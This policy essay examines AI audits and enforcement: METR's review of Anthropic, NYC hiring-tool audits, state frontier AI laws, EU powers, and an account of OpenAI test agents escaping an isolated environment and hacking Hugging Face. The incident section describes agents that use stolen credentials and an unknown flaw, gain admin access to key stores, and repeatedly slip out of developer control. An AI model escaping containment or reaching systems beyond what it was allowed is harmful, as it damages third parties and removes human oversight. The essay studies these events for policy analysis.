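Anthropic's policy on automated research depends on whether progress has doubled, so the company's wording mattered when its estimate was close to two. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic judged more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

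The public sentence was literally consistent with 1.97. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and METR's later measurement had a much larger margin of uncertainty, so nobody could have known whether the company was above or below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

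An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this, because the sentence contained no error and the qualification that changed its meaning was in a document only invited reviewers could read. This is a strong argument for the kind of access METR had.

### What readers can check

METR saw more evidence than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

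| Question | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did progress speed up? | Public scores of released models; METR's ranges under different assumptions | Key intermediate measures |
| How much of it is due to AI? | METR's reasoning in outline | Estimates of algorithmic progress; most of the evidence for the 80% guess |
| Will it speed up further? | METR's view that AI can't yet contribute autonomously to the most important parts of training | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |
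| Did the public August report mislead? | The public wording and the private passages that METR quotes | The rest of the private version |

A reader can therefore judge whether METR was careful and candid, but not whether it was right. Bot Mutiny lists several disclosures that help with the first judgment. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

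The British parliamentary committee that wants government to define acceptable risk asked for the full report on 27 November, seeking the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

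Byrne's distinction is sound, because publication would give the information to competitors, whereas showing it to a few people bound by confidentiality would not, unless one of them leaked it. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend redacted reports for the public and complete ones for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A second reader with full access would also reduce the reliance on METR's judgement. A parliamentary committee may lack the expertise to interpret training data, but it could ask a specialist body such as the UK AI Security Institute for help.

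Contact with outside evaluators has also caused conflict inside a company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, one of them reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

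### What happened when New York required audits

METR was there because Anthropic invited it. New York City, by contrast, requires audits of hiring tools much like the one in the earlier example. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

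The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has complied once it publishes the figure, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The fixed metric makes results comparable but also limits what the audit can find. Suppose 20% of the qualified women and 5% of the qualified men in the example have a career gap. The original tool accepts 85% of qualified people with a gap and 95% of those without. It therefore accepts 93% of the qualified women (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.95) and 94.5% of the qualified men. The ratio is 0.98, close to perfect, although the tool rejects qualified people with a gap three times as often as those without.

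In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the law's early effects. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The 95% of employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only to employers whose tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that uses no such tool, or treats the score as a minor factor among several, does not have to publish anything. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from one that is ignoring the law, a condition Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

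The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. The rate would be 100% if only the 18 employers with reports used such tools, but 9% if 200 employers did.

Employers' discretion may also have affected the published results. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but researchers can't tell from the published audits alone whether most of the tools were fair by this measure or whether employers with worse results stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

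A later review had better access. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32, so the difference must come from how the two teams looked or what they counted.

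The department also relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone that an audit of it should exist. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff, so even people who tried to complain might have failed.

A simple change would make the absence of a report informative. Every employer above a certain size would have to file a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool and why, and failing to file would be a breach. Regulators could then check a random sample of the employers that answered "no".

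### Three states prepare for auditors of frontier AI

Frontier developers are fewer and easier to identify, so a duty to audit them should leave less room for null compliance. Illinois enacted such a duty in 2026. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for catastrophic risk and update it annually.

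California has started by setting rules for auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

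Illinois requires audits, but California is still organising the standards for them and Virginia is still studying who should be allowed to do them. Until shared standards exist, an auditor's most concrete criteria will be those in the developer's own framework. An audit could then confirm that a developer kept its promises but, like an ISO certificate, would provide little evidence that the promises were adequate. A developer that promised less would also find the audit easier to pass.

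Requiring yearly audits before the standards are ready would let auditors learn what to ask for by doing audits, and would give firms a reason to train people. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends a similar approach in California's SB 53, which trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies verify it. The report presents this as a way to produce the evidence that stricter rules would need, and concludes that California will have to strengthen the organisations that do the assessing.

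### How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like the accounting firms that audit companies. Accountants have audited companies for more than a century, and investors in every large market depend on those audits. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how AI audits differ from financial ones.

A company pays the firm that audits its accounts, so the firm has a reason to keep its client happy. AI auditors can face the same conflict of interest. METR avoids it by relying on donations and accepting no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their models. But it still depends on those companies for access, which may influence an evaluator as much as a fee would. An audit required by law could reduce that dependence, provided developers can't replace an auditor who asks for too much. Brundage and colleagues want standard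 contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for disclosure of all financial ties and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

*Trust but Verify* proposes waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Of the people who worked on the paper, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California Office of Emergency Services. A year's wait before each such move would protect independence, but because the field is so small, it would also keep some of the few qualified people away from work that urgently needs them.

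The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on standards. An accountant checks a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write, using methods set out in a separate body of auditing standards. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes those methods for listed companies and inspects the firms that use them. AI has neither settled rules nor settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice different risks, but only if they can build tests that measure what they are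 supposed to, foresee how people will use a system and agree on which risks matter most.

Financial auditors can also check a company's claims with a third party. If a company says it has $50 million in the bank, the auditor asks the bank. AI auditors could check some claims the same way, for example by asking a cloud provider how much computing power a developer rented. But nobody outside Anthropic has a record of how much time Claude saved its researchers.

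Cotra's objection applies most to claims about the level of risk. It applies less to an audit of whether a company followed its own framework, because most of the questions in that audit are about past events that leave records, such as whether the board saw the report before the release or whether staff retested the filters. This work resembles financial auditing and doesn't require a settled science of loss of control. An auditor could start on it now and report separately, with much less confidence, on whether the risk is low. Presenting both findings under one heading would make the risk estimate look as certain as the check of the records.

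Investors can sue an accounting firm that approved false accounts, and the PCAOB can fine it or bar it from auditing. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The case also shows that this threat can fail to prevent a bad audit, since Andersen approved the accounts despite having a valuable reputation to lose. Its collapse came after Enron's investors had lost their money.

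Brundage and colleagues suggest a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, along with legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. If an auditor had to pay for every harm that followed a favourable report, no firm could afford to assess a model capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. But with complete immunity, a careless auditor would risk only its reputation, and that risk did too little to restrain Andersen. The best-practice condition is meant to avoid both problems, but a court can apply it only once someone has set out best practice in writing.

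## What regulators can enforce and what they have tried

An auditor can report that a developer broke a commitment, but only a regulator or a court can penalize the developer for it. Until 2026, a frontier AI company that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked damage to its reputation. Since then, California has required these companies by law to follow their frameworks, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has gained the power to fine companies that break its AI Act.

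### How a promise becomes enforceable

In the audit example, the developer's framework tells staff to hold back a release until the safeguards pass a new test. If the developer released a model without running that test, it could have to pay up to $1 million under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from using its own models internally.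 SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be, but once a developer publishes a rule about testing in its framework, it is legally required to follow it.

The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A promise about bias in hiring would fall outside the law.

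When the developer releases the model, it must publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If the report claims that the safeguards passed a test that never took place, that misleading statement is a separate violation. A reader who compares the report with the framework may notice if the test is left out. Employees who work on these risks may also tell the state Attorney General about a violation, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

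Only the Attorney General can then sue for a civil penalty. A court sets the amount based on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section does not let the state block a release or withdraw a model.

Most of this depends on someone noticing a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the example, the skipped test would probably stay secret unless an employee reported it.

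### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy most of SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. The table draws on the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

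| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated for most duties |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to believe that one occurred |
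| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million at first, $3 million for repeat violations |

New York and Illinois ordinarily give developers much less time to report an incident than California does, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Their deadlines also run from a clearer point, when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a developer could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was over. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

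New York has gone furthest in creating a regulator. Its new office can write rules and may consider requiring more reports than the statute lists. Large developers share the cost of the office and must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that California's SB 53 lacks. If the office enforces that requirement, a framework that would satisfy California might not be detailed enough for New York.

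According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York legislature amended the act to cut both maximum fines by 90%. The limit for a first violation was originally $10 million and is now $1 million, while each later violation carries a fine of up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Three violations could now cost a developer up to $7 million in New York, down from $70 million, and up to $3 million in California.

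Other states are considering similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, but adds that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace the state rules with stricter ones, weaker ones or none at all.

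### The incentive to promise less

Because the states penalise developers for breaking promises they chose themselves, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, and the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It can expect one violation a year (20 × 0.05). If its lawyers rewrite ten of the promises as things the company "may" do, it can expect only 0.5 violations a year, though the model is no safer.

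SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can dispute the justification, but the Attorney General can't reject it for being weak, and the company's new promises don't have to be as strong as the old ones.

Customers and employees, however, may prefer a company with firm commitments. The ban on misleading statements also bars a company from writing a vague framework and then advertising it as strict, though it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

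The fines may be too small to give companies much reason either to keep an expensive promise or to weaken one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The bad publicity and further lawsuits that might follow a finding are probably a stronger deterrent.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

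The first detailed public accusations under SB 53 came from outside government. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog alleged OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. The clearer case, in September, concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that under this framework OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The documents published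 with these models contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older *Preparedness Framework*, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in that framework. The missing tiers are therefore not evidence that OpenAI skipped its safety testing altogether.

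Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the published documents, but whether that breaks the law depends on information held mostly by OpenAI.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Did each model take more than 10^26 operations to train? | OpenAI's training records | SB 53's framework duty covers only models above that figure |
| Did the promise apply to every release since May, including previews? | The framework's exact wording | An exception or a later starting date would help OpenAI |
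| Did OpenAI assign tiers internally before each release? | Dated assessments and approvals | If it did, it may have kept the promise in its framework |
| Did the older assessments cover all four categories? | Both frameworks and the test results | If they did, OpenAI could argue that only the labels were missing |

Even a favourable answer to the third question might not be enough. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of assessments under its framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private, it would have to explain why they weren't among the results. It may redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

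OpenAI's position looks weakest on the fourth question. A cyber risk assessment under one framework could plausibly substitute for one under the other. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control and no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. If OpenAI has no other records for those two categories, the argument that only the labels were missing covers at most half of the promise.

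SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. A court could impose up to $3 million if it counted one violation for each release, or up to $12 million if it counted one for each missing tier (3 releases × 4 categories = 12 violations).

The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI's framework made a specific commitment. If the framework had promised only to "consider relevant risks as appropriate", nobody could have pointed to a missing tier. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed this. Unless regulators set a minimum for what a framework must contain, a successful case against OpenAI could lead companies to make their next frameworks vaguer.

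### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to City & State PA (2026). OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. It said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

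A frontier model evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, which is close to the danger that California's SB 53 was written to address. Yet the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

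1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

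A break-in at a company's database can't meet the first or third definition unless somebody is hurt. The second builds on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth comes closest to fitting, because the models escaped from an environment meant to contain them. But escaping through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception, and the word "materially" leaves a lot to the judgment of the developer, which initially decides whether it has anything to report.

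New York and Illinois use the same four definitions of an incident, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. It applies only to events that meet one of those definitions.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards the gap as a mistake. He had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before signing the narrower SB 53. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

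A legislature could improve the definition without making it much longer by requiring a report whenever a model enters a computer system outside the developer's control without the owner's permission. An engineer can establish that from access logs within days. Deciding whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a kind of risk estimate on which experts can differ by a factor of a hundred. The simpler rule would produce many reports of trivial events, so the receiving agency would need a way to sort them.

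### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The same day, news broke that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

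The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision lets public officials stop something that harms the community at large. SB 53 appears neither on the cover nor in the complaint's opening paragraphs. It could still play a supporting part, because California's courts allow an unfair competition claim to rest on a breach of another statute, and the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 requires compliance with a company's own published framework, though an internal policy is not always part of that framework.

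The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants fines of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, an injunction and an order for OpenAI to end the harm. It would take 400 such fines to match SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But a court might count each misleading statement, or each person misled, as a separate violation, which could make the total far higher. The injunction matters more than the fines because a judge could use it to tell OpenAI how to run its tests.

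No court has yet tested the state's allegations. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Stanciuc lists other incidents alleged in the complaint, including cases where agents took data from Australian government websites or gained administrator access to the system holding OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

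Much of the case depends on whether engineers knew that agents had escaped. If they knew and carried on, OpenAI's public assurances of close oversight would have been false when it made them. If the monitoring failed to detect the escapes, the state has good evidence of weak safeguards but will find it harder to show that anybody knowingly misled the public.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint states more narrowly that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those losses may have been as harmless as an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone, so the figure doesn't mean 80 attacks on other companies. To use it as proof that the July attack was foreseeable, the state would also need to show how many of the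 losses OpenAI knew about before July.

The state says it could not get that kind of detail. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe in detail all the incidents it knew about. Boone quotes Bonta as writing that the true extent of the violations is therefore unknown. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on disclosure, since California says it knows less than it needs to about events inside one company even after opening a formal investigation and issuing subpoenas.

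OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

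If other labs do have the same problem, that supports a rule covering all of them more than it helps OpenAI's defence in this suit, which rests on what OpenAI told the public and how it ran its own tests. Pusateri's account of an "extensive and transparent effort" also conflicts with the state's account of the subpoenas. A judge can resolve this by looking at what OpenAI handed over and, if necessary, ordering it to hand over more.

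That will take time. Almost four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the suit, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in between. Public nuisance cases can be very slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the case settled in 2019. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction to shorten the wait, but he would have to persuade a judge early in the case that the danger justifies one.

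### What the EU can demand

The EU regulates models more directly. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply even if a company has never written a safety framework, and revising a framework does not remove them.

A provider that signs and follows the voluntary Code of Practice can rely on it as evidence of compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must find another way to show the Commission that it meets them. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can't fine a company just for departing from the Code, since fines are for breaches of the Act. But a signatory that departs from the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance,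 and the Commission may take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these providers, can proceed in stages:

1. It can request documents and information. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine for that alone.
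2. If the information isn't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider has to give access, which may include the source code.
3. It can request corrective measures. These range from better safeguards to restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

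The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times what SB 53 allows for one violation.

These powers would have helped in both of the OpenAI cases. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework* are the same four that signatories must assess. The AI Office could therefore ask which tiers OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and when. OpenAI may already have told the office, because signatories send it nonpublic reports on their models. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the office could ask for a full list of incidents and fine a company that left some out.

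The Act also has a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol belonged to a family that OpenAI was already releasing, but the other model in the July test was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet cover it. Yet an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off may be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get.

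The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026 and later asked companies about incidents in their labs. As of early December, no resulting formal finding or fine was publicly known. Four months is a short time in European enforcement, so this is weak evidence about whether the office intends to use its stronger powers.

The office's capacity is a more pressing concern. The unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 people. METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and answered one narrow question with the company's cooperation. At that rate, 36 people who did nothing else could complete about 70 such reviews a year. If ten providers each released three models a year and the office examined each model for all four categories of risk, it would need 120 reviews a year. It will have to choose which models to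 examine and rely on the providers' own evidence for the rest.

### Britain's voluntary arrangement

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced groups of government testers, but it has no legal powers over developers, so it can't compel a company to provide a model, answer questions about an incident or delay a release. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* describes the UK's testing agreements as "non-statutory but influential".

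Goodwill may get the institute better access than a hostile legal demand would, and companies benefit when skilled testers find flaws before criminals do. But developers have the strongest reason to stop cooperating when testing matters most, such as when they expect a bad result or have just had an embarrassing accident. Other regulators could still act on part of the harm. If agents copied people's personal data, for instance, the Information Commissioner's Office could investigate under data protection law, though it would examine the data and not how the developer contained its model.

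### Disclosure first, or powers to inspect and stop

Supporters of SB 53 see its limited requirements as a strength. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment, while fixed technical requirements or approval before release would not. It adds that legislators can then write rules for "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

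The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes a more cautious version of the argument, treating SB 53 as a first step. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Evidence from a disclosure law is supposed to ease that dilemma, so the report recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

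The record so far on collecting evidence of AI incidents is poor. The Hugging Face attack demonstrated a risk about as clearly as an incident can without mass casualties, yet California read SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report it. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, after the victim had noticed. If rules should follow the evidence, a law must reliably collect that evidence, and a narrow definition of an incident makes this harder.

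A power to inspect would fix this without committing a government to any particular technical rule. Inspectors could ask for the dated record behind each promise in a framework, such as the tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and see within days whether it exists, without having to settle how dangerous the model is. Each extra person with access to a lab's secrets could leak them, and officials may ask for more than they can read. These are reasons to limit what inspectors can demand and how they handle it, but the state still shouldn't have to sue a company to learn how many times its models escaped.

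Whether regulators should have the power to stop a release is harder to judge. A fine comes too late for the victims if the harm is irreversible, and $1 million is trivial beside the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. But when an estimate of harm has a 200-fold range, an official could easily block a safe and useful model or approve a dangerous one. The official would also have no public standard to apply, because governments haven't decided how much risk is acceptable. The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model has the same problem, and nobody will know how well it works until the Commission tries to use it against a company that resists.

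A more limited power would let a regulator stop a release only when the developer hasn't met the conditions in its own framework, such as passing a safeguard test first. This would avoid part of the problem, because the official would check a record rather than forecast a catastrophe. However, a developer that could lose months of sales for breaking a promise would have a much stronger reason to promise little than one facing a $1 million fine. A legislature that wanted such a power would therefore also have to set a minimum for what developers must promise in their frameworks, which California, New York and Illinois have so far left to the companies.
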